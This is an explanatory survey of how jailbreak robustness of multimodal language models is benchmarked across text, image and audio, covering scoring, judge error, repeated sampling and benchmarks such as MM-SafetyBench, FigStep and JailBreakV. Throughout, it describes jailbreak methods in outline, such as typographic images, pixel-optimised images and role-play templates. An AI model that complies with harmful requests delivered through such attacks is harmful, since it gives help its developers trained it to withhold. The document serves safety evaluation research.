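# Benchmarking jailbreak robustness across text, image and audio inputs to multimodal language models

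## Multimodal models, jailbreaks and how success is scored

A multimodal language model accepts other kinds of input besides text. The form of an input, such as text, image, audio or video, is its modality. A vision-language model takes images as well as text. An audio-language model takes sound directly, without first transcribing it, and an omni-modal model takes text, images, audio and usually video, alone or together. These models normally reply in text, and sometimes in speech.

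Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with fraud or malware. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help it was trained to refuse. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the word to mobile phones, where it meant getting round the manufacturer's restrictions on a device, above all on Apple's iPhone from 2007 onwards. A jailbreak of a language model need not involve trickery. If a model declines a typed request but answers the same words read aloud, the recording counts as a jailbreak.

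### How pictures and sound reach a language model

A language model computes on sequences of vectors (lists of numbers). A tokenizer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an embedding table maps each token to a vector. Developers must convert any other input into vectors of the same size or into text, and they commonly do this in one of three ways.

The most widespread design uses an encoder, a separate neural network that turns raw pixels or sound into a compact series of vectors. Liu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses against Multimodal Generative Models*, describe the usual assembly as an encoder, a language model already trained on text, and an interface between the two. The interface is typically a small trained component, called a projector or adapter, that maps the encoder's output into the language model's embedding space. Arora,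 Chang and colleagues (2025), in *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models*, describe the steps for speech. The encoder turns a waveform into a sequence of vectors. The adapter shortens that sequence and gives each vector the same dimension, *d′*, as the text embeddings. The language model then receives the *L′* speech vectors and the *N′* text vectors joined into one table of (*L′* + *N′*) rows and *d′* columns, and processes both alike.

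The adapter can be small. In *TS-OPD* (2026), it consists of a few convolutional and linear layers between Whisper, a widely used speech encoder, and a four-billion-parameter text model. Much larger systems use the same design. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that converts text, audio, images and silent video into a single sequence of representations. Each vector from its audio encoder covers about 160 milliseconds of sound, so a ten-second spoken request becomes about 60 vectors, none of which has to match the vector of any word.

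Another method turns sound into discrete tokens by matching each short stretch of audio to an entry in a learned codebook, so that speech becomes a sequence of symbols, much like text. *Adapting Text LLMs to Speech via Multimodal Depth Up-Scaling* (2026) adds speech tokens to an existing text model's vocabulary and trains embeddings for them while keeping the original text embeddings frozen. *JALMBench* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sorts the open audio-language models it tested into a continuous group, which includes Qwen2-Audio and SALMONN, and a discrete group, which includes SpeechGPT and GLM-4-Voice. Images can also be tokenized, and Liu and colleagues cite a model, Emu3, that tokenizes text, images and video into one discrete space.

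In the oldest design, called a cascade, a separate system transcribes the speech and passes the text to the language model. (The equivalent for images is a model that describes the picture in words.) Arora and colleagues call the cascade a strong baseline for many tasks, though it discards tone of voice and emotion, adds delay, and passes on transcription errors. By the definition above, the language model in a cascade is not an audio-language model, since it never receives sound. A cascade is attractive for safety because the language model receives ordinary text, and whatever it learned about refusing typed requests should still apply, apart from errors in the transcript.

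Whether a model receives inputs as vectors that bypass its vocabulary is a poor guide even to its ordinary behaviour, let alone its safety behaviour. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) compared audio-language models with cascades built on the same underlying text model. Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio both take sound in directly, but Ultravox was nearly indistinguishable from its matched cascade, as though it made a hidden transcript, while Qwen2-Audio behaved quite differently from its own. Whether refusals carry over from text to speech therefore needs to be measured for each model.

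### Safety training, and why text came first

A model trained only to predict text has no particular tendency to refuse requests, so developers add one afterwards. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model on example requests paired with suitable replies, including refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare alternative replies, and further training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) adds two more approaches: methods that optimise directly on such preferences, and safeguards written into the prompt. Except for the prompt safeguards, these methods all rely on training examples. The model learns to refuse requests involving fraud, for instance, from many examples rather than an explicit rule, and how far that tendency extends beyond them is an open question in each case.

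Most of the instances have been text, for two reasons. One is that, as Peng and colleagues point out, developers typically build an audio-language model by attaching an audio encoder to a text model that has already had its safety training, so the finished system inherits some of that training and may or may not get more. The other is the available data. When Pan, Fu and colleagues (2025) wanted to try existing safety-training datasets on omni-modal models in *Omni-SafetyBench*, they had two text-only sets and two image-and-text sets, and they report that no other types were available. Large developers may well hold private data of other kinds, which outsiders cannot check.

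Researchers in this field commonly expect a model to be safest when the request is typed and less safe when it comes in any other form. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026) write in their survey, *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, that "safety alignment is commonly strongest for text", while images, audio and video offer other channels for conveying or hiding harmful intent.

The expectation is reasonable but still a hypothesis. The survey collects studies of attacks, and a successful image attack does not by itself show that the same request would have failed as text. The survey's coverage is also uneven. Of the 65 works whose experiments Jain and colleagues tabulate, 58 involve images or video and 9 involve audio. Only 21 target safety training, while the rest try to cause errors, hijack instructions or corrupt training. A proper test of the claim would put the same request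 to the same model in several modalities and count how often each version succeeds.

### One request through a benchmark

As a harmless example, suppose a developer has trained a model to refuse all cake recipes. A benchmark for this model starts from a seed request, here "Explain how to bake a lemon cake," and makes a version of it in each modality.

Real benchmarks need hundreds of seeds, which researchers collect in different ways. In *MMJailBench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) constructed 272 harmful intents across nine domains, removed near-duplicates by measuring similarity of meaning, and checked the rest by hand. Pan and colleagues drew 972 seeds from five existing datasets, some of which contained images, audio or video, and rewrote every seed as text.

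The next step is to render the seed in each modality. The text version of the cake request is the typed sentence. For the image version, a program draws the sentence as a typographic image, a picture that shows written words. For the audio version, a speech synthesiser reads the sentence aloud. The carrier is the modality in which the instruction itself reaches the model, so the three versions share a seed but have different carriers. A parallel benchmark presents the same seeds in every modality it tests.

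Rendering text as images or audio can introduce errors, so Pan and colleagues ran a text recogniser over their typographic images and a speech recogniser over their recordings, and required the output to match the original words exactly. On the first pass, 97.8% of the typographic images and 98.4% of the plain recordings matched, and they corrected the rest. They also adjusted the typed text that accompanies an image or recording so that it refers to what is there.

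The benchmark then sends each version to the model, normally as a single message in a fresh conversation, and stores the reply. Wang and colleagues, for example, collected 261,120 replies from 16 models.

The judge is the person or model that decides whether a response is harmful. Wang and colleagues used GPT-5, which scored each reply from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. Pan and colleagues had five language models vote on whether each reply was harmful and, separately, on whether it was a refusal. Three-to-two splits went to human reviewers. Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026), in *Same Model, Different Weakness*, used only human judges, in panels of nine trained annotators who did not know which model had produced a reply or whether the prompt had included an image.

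In the cake example, "I can't help with cakes" scores 1 and a complete recipe scores 5. Replies in between are harder to score, such as one that lists the ingredients and then advises the user to consult a pastry chef. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* points out that an attack success rate depends on the judge telling refusal, partial compliance and harmful completion apart. The rate also depends on the benchmark's threshold for success. Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful if the reply scores 4 or above, so the list of ingredients would probably not qualify. Ford and colleagues count any reply that an annotator rated above 1, so it very likely would.

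The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test inputs that draw a response judged harmful. With *N* inputs, a score *s* for each reply and a threshold of 4, Wang and colleagues write it as

$$ASR = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{I}(s_i \ge 4)$$

where the symbol 𝕀 equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. (Papers on speech also use the letters ASR for automatic speech recognition, sometimes on the same page.) Say the cake benchmark has 200 seeds. If 10 typed requests and 24 spoken ones draw a full recipe, the rates are 5% and 12%, and the seven points between them are the benchmark's estimate of what the change of carrier did.

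The refusal rate is the share of test inputs that the model declines to answer. It and the attack success rate need not add up to 100%, because some replies neither help nor refuse. If the model refuses 150 of the 200 spoken requests and helps with 24, its refusal rate is 75%, and the other 26 replies do neither. Some of these may be vague remarks about the history of baking. Others may come from a model that misheard the question, so some benchmarks add a conditional attack success rate, counted only over inputs that the model understood.

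A model that refused every message would have an attack success rate of zero, the best possible score, but it would be useless. Refusing a harmless request, such as one for a bread recipe, is called over-refusal, and a benchmark made up entirely of harmful requests cannot detect it. Separate test sets measure over-refusal; *MCBench* (2026) names two for multimodal models, MOSSBench and MMSafeAware. A fall in attack success rate after safety training means little without knowing whether the model also refuses more harmless requests.

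### What a difference between modalities can mean

At least three different things could explain why a study finds a higher attack success rate for "multimodal" inputs than for text.

The gap may come from the channel that carries the request. To test this, one keeps the words fixed and changes only the channel, for example by typing the lemon-cake request in one run and presenting it as a typographic image or a recording in another. Wang and colleagues do this for text and images. If a gap appears and the model could read or hear the request, its refusals depend on how the request was delivered. This comparison bears most directly on the expectation about text.

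An image may also be added to a request that stays in its original text form. It might show a kitchen, for example, or a pastry chef's identity card. Wang and colleagues use five types of accompanying image, including dangerous scenes, professional roles and authorisation documents. For diagnosis, they also use irrelevant images, because adding any image might change a model's response, whatever it shows. The audio equivalent is noise laid over a recording, which Pan and colleagues include as a separate version. A gap between results with and without an image can appear even though the model receives the whole harmful request in plain text.

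An attack may also be specific to one modality. Peng and colleagues separate such attacks from the rest. Their benchmark has 246 plain harmful requests, typed and spoken; four attack methods devised for text, which they also convert to speech; and four that other researchers devised for audio models, most of which manipulate the sound itself. An edited waveform has no text equivalent, so a high success rate for it shows how vulnerable a model is to a determined attacker using audio, but not that audio is weaker than text, unless someone attacks the text channel with equal determination.

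An attacker has no reason to care which of these is responsible, and the overall rate may be what matters when deciding whether to release a model. But anyone trying to repair the model will find the distinction hard to ignore. Training on spoken and pictured requests is an obvious response to a carrier gap, but it would do little for a model that complies when shown an official-looking document.

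Many benchmarks nevertheless blend the three. Wang and colleagues criticize earlier benchmarks for tying each prompt to a particular picture, so that the harmful intent, its phrasing, the image and the carrier all vary together. The otherwise careful study by Ford and colleagues also blends them. Each of its 363 scenarios has a text-only and a multimodal version that use the same attack strategy, such as role play. But the multimodal versions come in three forms: 211 pair harmful text with a harmless image, 89 put the text inside an image, and 63 pair a harmful image with a harmless or ambiguous caption. Ford and colleagues include the form as a variable in their statistical model of attack success, so an analyst can separate the effects of the three forms. The single multimodal success rate for each model combines them. Since 58% of the prompts behind that rate are typed requests with a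 harmless picture attached, it is weak evidence of whether a model refuses less when the words themselves arrive as an image.

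## What must be held equal to compare modalities

If a benchmark puts the same 200 requests to a model as text and as speech, and the attack success rates are 5% and 12%, the difference may not mean that the model refuses spoken requests less reliably. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many published conclusions of this form do not follow from the numbers. The paper treats an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, so comparing two rates makes sense only if the underlying probabilities are of the same kind and the benchmark measures both properly. It likens an invalid comparison to a drug trial that compares three-year survival on the standard treatment with two-year survival on the new one, which would be uninformative however many patients took part.

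Their examples compare models and attack methods, but the reasoning carries over to modalities. In notation adapted from theirs, the probability of success in modality *m* is

$$\alpha_m = \Pr_{P \sim D}\left[\, s\big(L(m(P)),\, P\big) = 1 \,\right]$$

where *P* is a request from some population *D*, *m(P)* is that request rendered in the modality, *L* is the model, and *s* is an ideal standard that returns 1 when the reply really is harmful. The effect of speech is the difference between α for audio and α for text while *D*, *L* and *s* stay fixed. In practice a rendering may alter the meaning, or the model may understand one form better. One form may get more tries. The judge may make more mistakes on one, a filter may guard only one, and the requests themselves may differ. Any of these can produce a gap between modalities, or hide one.

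### The same meaning

Pan and colleagues checked their renderings with automatic transcription, which catches wrong words but doesn't test whether a person would take the same meaning from the result. That is uncertain when a benchmark places the request inside a longer dialogue or mixes it with other sounds. *Speech-Audio Compositional Attacks on Multimodal LLMs and Their Mitigation with SALMONN-Guard* (2025) includes a listening test to check this, using 25 recordings from each part of the benchmark and measuring how often listeners noticed the harmful content. If people miss the content, a model's failure to notice it is not evidence about its safety training.

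Converting a typed request to audio or an image also adds to it. A recording has a voice with an accent and a mood, and a typographic image usually comes with a typed instruction to read the picture and respond. The plain typed request lacks this instruction, so the two versions differ in more than modality. Evaluators can control for these additions by giving the typed version an equivalent introduction ("Respond to the request below") and by using several neutral voices, so that the speech results don't depend on a single speaker.

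### The same comprehension

Models do not understand the same content equally well in every modality, and this is clearest with harmless questions. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *XModBench*, collected 10,220 items that each exist as text, as a picture or video, and as sound. A barking dog can be a photograph, a recording or the words "dog barking". Each multiple-choice question presents the subject in one modality and four possible answers in another, so guessing scores 25%. Three modalities allow six such pairings for each item, which makes 61,320 questions.

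Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model tested, averaged 70.6%, compared with 91.5% for people. To compare text with audio, the benchmark swaps one for the other and leaves the rest of the question unchanged. When the subject was a picture or video, replacing written answers with audio lowered Gemini's score by 27.8 points. When the answers were pictures or videos, replacing a written subject with audio lowered it by 20.9 points. The paper adds these two drops to report a disparity of 49 points, but their average is about 24.

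That figure would badly overstate the problem for spoken requests, because much of the benchmark concerns music, movement and environmental noise. In one subtask, which is closer to what safety benchmarks do, the model hears or sees some words and picks the matching text from options that differ by only a word or two. The table gives *XModBench* scores, in per cent, for models from 2024 and 2025 on questions with written answers.

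| Model | All tasks, heard | All tasks, seen | Word recognition, heard | Word recognition, seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.0 | 88.6 | 97.2 | 99.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 62.0 | 76.3 | 94.6 | 97.2 |
| Baichuan Omni 1.5 | 47.8 | 73.0 | 87.1 | 92.6 |
| VideoLLaMA 2 | 48.6 | 66.8 | 69.0 | 83.9 |

Clearly spoken and clearly printed words are nearly equivalent for the stronger models but 15 points apart for the weakest one here. A benchmark that tests such a weak model therefore partly measures how well it understands speech.

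A model that misses the point of a request will rarely give a harmful answer to it, and a judge may record the result as safe, as Pan and colleagues warn. Some invented numbers show how much this can matter:

| | Text | Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent | 200 | 200 |
| Requests understood | 198 | 120 |
| Harmful replies | 20 | 15 |
| Attack success rate | 10.0% | 7.5% |
| Conditional attack success rate | 10.1% | 12.5% |

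Speech looks safer on the raw rates, but more dangerous when counting only requests the model understood. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) reports rates of the second kind, about 10% for Phi4 and 11.4% for Qwen2.

The conditional rate has its own problem, because the 120 recordings that the model understood are not a random sample of the 200. They are probably the shorter requests in everyday words, which the model may be more willing to answer in any modality. Comparing audio and text on the same 120 requests would show the effect, assuming that the model understood all of them as text. If 18 of the 20 harmful replies to typed requests fall in this set, its text rate is 15.0%, and text is the weaker channel after all. If only 12 do, the text rate is 10.0% and audio is weaker. The figures in the table are compatible with either result.

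Looking only at successful attacks gave a misleading result in *MUSE* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether an attacker gains by switching modality between turns of a conversation. On all six models, successful conversations using one gradual style of attack reached compliance sooner with switching. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, took 4.5 turns on average with switching and 5.8 without. When the team also counted the conversations that never succeeded, they found no sign that switching sped up compliance.

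One way to make the comparison fair is to include only the requests that the model understood in both forms, but the result then leaves out the hard ones.

Another option is to keep all 200 requests and calculate the lowest and highest possible rates of harmful replies. If the model had understood the other 80 recordings, it might have answered none of them harmfully or all of them, so the audio rate would lie between 15/200 (7.5%) and 95/200 (47.5%). The same calculation for text gives 10% to 11%. The ranges overlap, so we can't tell which channel is weaker. If the model had instead understood 190 recordings and given 24 harmful replies, the audio range would be 12% to 17%. That is entirely above the text range, so audio would be weaker however the model would have answered the missing requests. These bounds make no assumptions about the missing requests, but they are only useful when few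 are missing.

Matched harmless requests offer a further check on comprehension. *SpeechJBB* (2026) studies speech that switches between languages, and its harmless set uses the same constructions as its harmful one. Switching reduced compliance with the harmless requests from 70.9% to 55.7% and raised off-topic replies from 4.6% to 16.7%, so the models understood less. The jailbreak rate still rose, from 16.39% to 20.92%. Since poorer comprehension should lower that rate, the paper concludes that misunderstanding cannot explain the rise. This is persuasive for total misunderstanding, but a model might still catch the topic of a request and miss the part that marks it as harmful, which would raise the rate. If both rates had fallen, the check also could not have shown how much of the drop in jailbreaks came from improved refusal.

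A faulty reply can also look like a safe one. Of the failed spoken attacks on Qwen2.5-Omni that *Now You Hear Me* (2026) examined, only 13.1% ended in a real refusal. In the rest, the model stopped early, repeated itself, or both.

### The same number of attempts

Some studies send a typed request once but try an audio or image attack in many variants, and count the request as a success if any variant works. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is

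$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If each jailbreak attempt has a 2% chance of succeeding, 40 independent attempts have about a 55% chance of producing at least one success. A benchmark that allowed one attempt for text and 40 for audio could therefore report success rates of 2% and 55% even if the model were equally robust to both.

The formula assumes that tries are independent and *p* is constant, and neither is likely across a whole benchmark. Suppose that 4 of 200 requests always succeed and the other 196 never do. The single-try rate is again 2%, but the rate after 40 tries is also 2%. Real models fall between this case and the formula, so converting a single-try rate into a 40-try rate, or back, requires the record of individual attempts.

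Chouldechova and colleagues found that a well-known comparison of attacks on Llama 2, a model from 2023, had given the attacks unequal numbers of tries. Huang and colleagues had reported success rates of 89% for their own attack and 31% for an older one, but the 89% came from the best of 392 replies to each request and the 31% from a single reply. At 392 tries, even a 1% chance per try gives a 98% chance of at least one success. Chouldechova's team reran part of the experiment, varying the sampling settings, which control how varied a model's replies are. The single-try success rate stayed near 20% under most settings, but some settings gave more requests a small chance of success instead of practically none, and repeated tries turned those small chances into successes.

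They also sent unaltered requests, with no attack applied, to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and sampled 50 replies to each. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. An earlier evaluation reported 88% for the best of 17 attack methods. Different judges scored the two results, so the five-point difference means little, but the results suggest that repeated sampling alone can achieve much of the success attributed to a sophisticated method.

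A comparison across modalities should give each one the same number of tries, report the single-try success rate next to the best-of-*k* rate, and include a control in which the plain typed request also gets *k* tries. These steps are simple but require more queries.

### Equally accurate judging

A judge's sensitivity is the share of harmful replies that it flags as harmful. Its false-positive rate is the share of harmless replies that it flags by mistake. Together they determine what a benchmark reports:

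$$\text{observed rate} = \text{sensitivity} \times \text{true rate} + \text{false-positive rate} \times (1 - \text{true rate})$$

Suppose the true jailbreak success rate is 5% in both text and audio, and the judge catches 90% of harmful replies in each. If it wrongly flags 5% of the harmless replies to text, the observed text rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.05 × 95%, or 9.25%. If it wrongly flags 10% of the harmless replies to audio, the observed audio rate is 14%. Audio attacks would then appear about 50% more successful than text attacks, even though the true rates are equal. False positives have a large effect here because 95% of the replies are harmless, and the judge can wrongly flag any of them.

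Equal overall accuracy does not prevent this. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that both have a true rate of 50% and a judge that is 80% accurate on each, yet the observed rates average 46% and 60%. (Sensitivities of 76% and 90%, with false-positive rates of 16% and 30%, produce exactly that.)

Repeated attempts increase the effect of the judge's false positives. If a model never gives a harmful reply but the judge has a 5% false-positive rate, then after 40 independent tries at each request, the judge will have flagged at least one reply for 87% of requests. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found this effect in an attack that samples very many variants. In one comparison, the attack had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after a correction for the share of the judge's positives that people confirmed.

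#### How good are the judges?

The same paper compared four automated judges with human labels and found them only slightly better than a coin toss on average. The sample was hard, however, because another automated judge had already flagged all 6,642 replies as harmful, and the human labellers agreed on only 1,437 of them (22%). The sample excluded replies that this first judge had passed as harmless, which make up most of an ordinary benchmark and are usually easy to grade. The result therefore shows that judges are poor at sorting replies that another judge has already flagged, a narrower claim than the title suggests. Accuracy also varied with the model and the attack, which matters more for comparing modalities. For direct requests, one judge correctly graded 45% of replies from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model.

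A weak grader can also look accurate when many of the replies are easy refusals. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) gave eight automated graders the same 900 replies and the same instructions. The share they labelled as compliant ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. On a second set of 900, one small grader found no compliant replies but still agreed with the reference grader 78.0% of the time, because most of the replies were refusals. The weak graders tended to label harmful answers as evasive when they were framed as fiction or history. The same grader would therefore treat an image attack that uses role play differently from a text attack that does not. As a free check, Bin Safi suggests printing how many replies the grader put in each category and looking for a category that is suspiciously empty.

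Misunderstood requests can raise an attack success rate as well as lower it, because some scorers count any reply without a refusal phrase as a success. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), an attack that translates requests into less common languages succeeded in 96.0% of 150 cases according to a scorer of this kind, 62.7% according to a fine-tuned scorer, and 2.7% according to a third. The attack ranked first among eight under two of the scorers and last under the other. For one of the models, 31 of the 50 replies only translated the request back into English. A scorer that looks for refusal phrases would also count a reply as a success if an audio-language model transcribed a spoken request instead of answering it.

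In *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (2026), the judge matched human labels on 95.07% of question-answering cases where the harmful content was in the image and 94.05% where it was in the text. Its accuracy fell to 79.91% when it had to assess an edited picture on its own. This suggests that a judge's accuracy depends more on the form of the output than on the form of the input, which is somewhat reassuring for benchmarks whose models reply in text. However, as noted above, overall accuracy can hide different kinds of error.

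The judge may also need to see the input image, since a reply such as "Yes, those two are fine together" may be harmless or dangerous depending on what the picture shows. *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese* (2026) tests this by having Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-4o grade 400 human-labelled cases with and without the image. When the image only displays the words of the request, it is easier to give the judge the original written goal and the reply, as *MUSE* does for every modality.

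#### Correcting for judge error

If the error rates are known, one can run the formula backwards. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits the method to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} - \text{false-positive rate}}{\text{sensitivity} - \text{false-positive rate}}$$

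For audio in the example above, that is (14% − 10%) / (90% − 10%), which returns the correct 5%.

The judge's error rates have to be estimated from replies that people have labelled, with a separate set for each modality. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing one set elsewhere assumes that the judge behaves the same way everywhere. If it does not, the correction can make the comparison worse. In the example, applying a pooled false-positive rate of 7.5% to both modalities gives corrected rates of 2.1% for text and 7.9% for audio, a wider false gap than before. The correction is also unstable when the judge is weak. With a sensitivity of 60% and a false-positive rate of 45%, the correction divides by only 0.15, so an error of one point in the observed rate becomes nearly seven points in the corrected rate. Each set also needs many labels, because five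 false positives among 100 harmless replies are compatible with a true false-positive rate anywhere from about 2% to 11%.

A more modest approach is to check whether judge error could explain the particular gap in question. For *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, a human annotator labelled 250 replies from four experimental conditions and agreed with the judge on 80% of them. Using the human's labels instead would have changed the success rates by between −3.4 and +7.2 points, depending on the condition, without changing the main orderings. But the shifts at the two extremes differ by more than ten points, so a smaller gap between those two conditions might have disappeared or reversed. Human annotators also disagree with each other. In one of Bin Safi's sets, two annotators agreed on 85.0% of the replies they both rated.

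### The same filters and the same requests

Commercial systems often place separate filters before or after the model. A filter that scans typed messages may not check the words in an image, and a provider may screen speech transcripts with different software. The filters alone could then cause a gap in robustness between modalities. This hardly matters for assessing the product as a whole, but it would mislead anyone studying how well the model's safety training carries over between modalities.

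If the model's weights are public, researchers can run it without filters. Otherwise, they can at least record filtered requests separately. When a provider's filter causes persistently empty replies, *MUSE* counts them as non-responses rather than refusals. It excludes a run if a filter stops the judge from giving a verdict, and reports how many runs remain. It excluded only 38 of 6,900 multi-turn runs for this reason, but they clustered in the most extreme categories of harm, where even a few missing cases can shift a rate.

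The mix of requests matters just as much, since a benchmark may take its typed requests from one dataset and its image requests from another. In Bin Safi's data, requests from MaliciousInstruct avoided refusal 58.1% of the time and those from AdvBench 42.8%, with the same model, attacks and grader. Weighting the two sets to have the same balance of harm categories reduced the difference from 15.3 points to 11.4, and the interval for the remaining difference includes zero. Weighting is worth doing when there is no alternative, but two requests in the same category can still differ greatly. A parallel benchmark removes this problem by using the same requests in every modality.

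Seeds must be harmful as well as identical across modalities. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten requests that an earlier study had classed as prohibited political activity. They judged that a helpful answer would clearly break the provider's policy for one request and clearly would not for two, and that the other seven were borderline. If a model answers a harmless seed when it is typed but mishears it when it is spoken, the model will appear safer in speech, even though a harmless seed cannot test whether it refuses harmful requests.

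### Paired tests on matched requests

A parallel benchmark also has a statistical advantage. Because each request appears in both modalities, evaluators can count the requests whose outcome changed between them. McNemar's test uses only these requests, since those that succeeded in both forms or failed in both do not help show which form is weaker. If modality made no difference, a request that succeeded in only one form would be equally likely to have succeeded in text or in audio.

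Suppose 20 of 200 requests succeed as text and 34 succeed as audio (10% and 17%). If 16 succeed in both forms, then 4 succeed only as text and 18 only as audio. A fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 0.4% of the time, so chance is a poor explanation. If only 4 succeed in both forms, the split is 16 to 30, and a fair coin would give one at least that uneven about 5.4% of the time. The success rates are the same in both cases, but the evidence that the modalities differ is much weaker in the second. Readers can't tell which case applies if a paper reports only the two percentages.

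*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* uses 50 requests per model, and with that few, even large gaps between modalities can go undetected. Five successes in 50 give a rate of 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 22%. For 20 successes in 200, the interval runs from about 6% to 15%. Pairing the requests across modalities helps, but McNemar's exact test still requires at least six requests to change in one direction, with none changing in the other, to reach the usual 5% threshold. Six requests are a gap of 12 percentage points out of 50, and 3 points out of 200. A small benchmark that reports "no significant difference between modalities" may therefore have had too few requests to detect one.

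Paired comparisons also need correction for multiple testing, since a study that runs 24 tests at the 5% threshold should expect about one false positive. *MUSE* used 200 goals, paired its comparisons by goal, and applied such a correction. It made 24 comparisons between conversations that switched modality and conversations that stayed in text. In 18 of them the confidence interval included zero, and in the other six the attacks succeeded more often in text. One difference in full compliance remained significant after correction. GPT-4o's rate was 11.9 points lower when the modality switched, with a confidence interval from 4.6 to 19.1. Poorer comprehension could explain this drop as easily as firmer refusal.

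## Image benchmarks assembled from known attacks

Researchers built most image benchmarks to find out which published attacks work on which models, so these benchmarks do not hold meaning, comprehension, effort and judging equal across modalities. This design is the earliest in the field and still the most common. Researchers collect harmful requests, apply several published image attacks to them, send the results to a range of models, and report an attack success rate for each pair of attack and model.

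### The attacks they collect

Some attacks move the request, or the part most likely to trigger a refusal, from the typed message into a typographic image (a picture of words), and the typed message refers to it. Others use a picture related to the request, usually from an image generator. For the lemon-cake request, that might be a photograph of a lemon cake with a question about how to bake the item shown. Weng, Xu and colleagues (2024) call both kinds generation-based in *MMJ-Bench*. Both are based on the intuition, described earlier, that developers do most of their safety training on text.

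A third family of attacks uses an optimisation algorithm to adjust an image's pixels until the model becomes more likely to comply. The resulting image may look like an ordinary photograph or like coloured noise. The algorithm normally needs access to the model's internals. Attackers without that access can optimise the image against a model whose weights are public and hope that it also works on other models.

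Some attacks move part of the request from the text into the image as written words, whereas attacks that use an optimised image usually leave the request in plain text.

### MM-SafetyBench and FigStep

For *MM-SafetyBench*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write questions in 13 scenarios taken from the usage policies of OpenAI and Llama 2, then discarded any that GPT-4 would answer precisely, which left 1,680. They extracted a key phrase from each question and made three images of it: a generated picture, a typographic image, and the two stacked together. This produced 5,040 image-text pairs. They then rewrote the typed questions to refer to the image instead of stating the phrase. Later benchmarks have reused these questions as seeds for other modalities.

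They tested 12 open models, with GPT-4 as the judge. The fullest results are for LLaVA-1.5, a vision-language model from 2023 built on the text model Vicuna. The table gives attack success rates, in per cent, for its 7-billion-parameter version. The last two columns are averages of the published figures for each scenario.

| Version of the question | All 13 scenarios | 8 scenarios such as fraud and malware | 5 political and professional scenarios |
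|---|---|---|---|
| Typed only | 41.0 | 11.4 | 88.4 |
| With a generated picture | 45.4 | 16.1 | 92.2 |
| With a typographic image | 71.5 | 55.2 | 97.6 |
| With both | 72.1 | 55.6 | 98.6 |

The overall average understates the effect of the typographic image. In the five political and professional scenarios, the judge counts a reply as unsafe if, for example, the model gives financial advice without saying that it is unqualified or fails to decline a political task. LLaVA-1.5 failed most of these questions with no attack at all, so its failure rate had little room to rise. In the other eight scenarios, the typographic image raised the rate of unsafe replies from 11% to 55%.

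The image may not be the whole cause of this large effect. The typed baseline states the request directly, while the attack splits it into a phrase and a question that refers to the phrase. A useful control would be to type both parts, with "lemon cake" on one line and a question about baking that item on the next. If this also succeeded 55% of the time, the indirect wording would explain the result without the picture. The small effect of the generated pictures is also ambiguous, since the model has to infer the missing phrase from a picture and may get it wrong.

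A smaller experiment by Liu and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of the image. They paired each of 300 harmful questions with a related image from the web and with a random one. With random images, LLaVA-1.5 complied with about 5% of the questions on illegal activity and 2% of those on hate speech, and related images raised both rates considerably. They suggest that a relevant image activates the connection between vision and language, which developers usually train without safety data. That would explain the result, but so would a simpler effect, in which a relevant image makes the model more likely to answer any question fully, harmful or not.

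They measured refusals separately and found no model with both a low attack success rate and a high refusal rate. IDEFICS, another open model, looked safe because it produced irrelevant text.

Gong and colleagues released FigStep in the same month, November 2023. FigStep puts the whole request, reworded, into a typographic image and adds a harmless typed instruction. Its dataset, SafeBench, contains 500 harmful requests on 10 topics, according to *JailBreakV* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024). An unrelated benchmark has the same name. *SafeBench* (2024) criticizes earlier benchmarks for poor requests and unreliable grading, and replaces the single judge with a group of models that deliberate like a jury. FigStep has stayed in use more as an attack than as a dataset, and all three collections described below include it.

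### JailBreakV: text attacks with pictures attached

Luo and colleagues tested whether attacks devised for text-only models still work on vision-language models. They collected 2,000 harmful requests under 16 safety policies and turned them into 89,940 attacks using four published text methods, such as role-play templates and persuasive rewording. They tried these on eight text models and kept the 5,000 that worked on the most models. They paired each of these separately with a blank image, random noise, an unrelated photograph, and a generated picture on the topic, which made 20,000 tests. Another 8,000 tests use attacks made for images, from FigStep and the three MM-SafetyBench versions. They ran the tests on ten open vision-language models, all from 2024 or earlier, and judged the responses with Llama Guard, a language model trained to classify harmful content.

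The text attacks succeeded 56.5% of the time on average across the ten models, and the image attacks about 13%. (The paper's prose gives 50.5% for the text attacks, but the figures in its results table average 56.5%, and only the higher number fits the reported overall rate of 44%.) The paper concludes that these models are less robust to text attacks than to image attacks.

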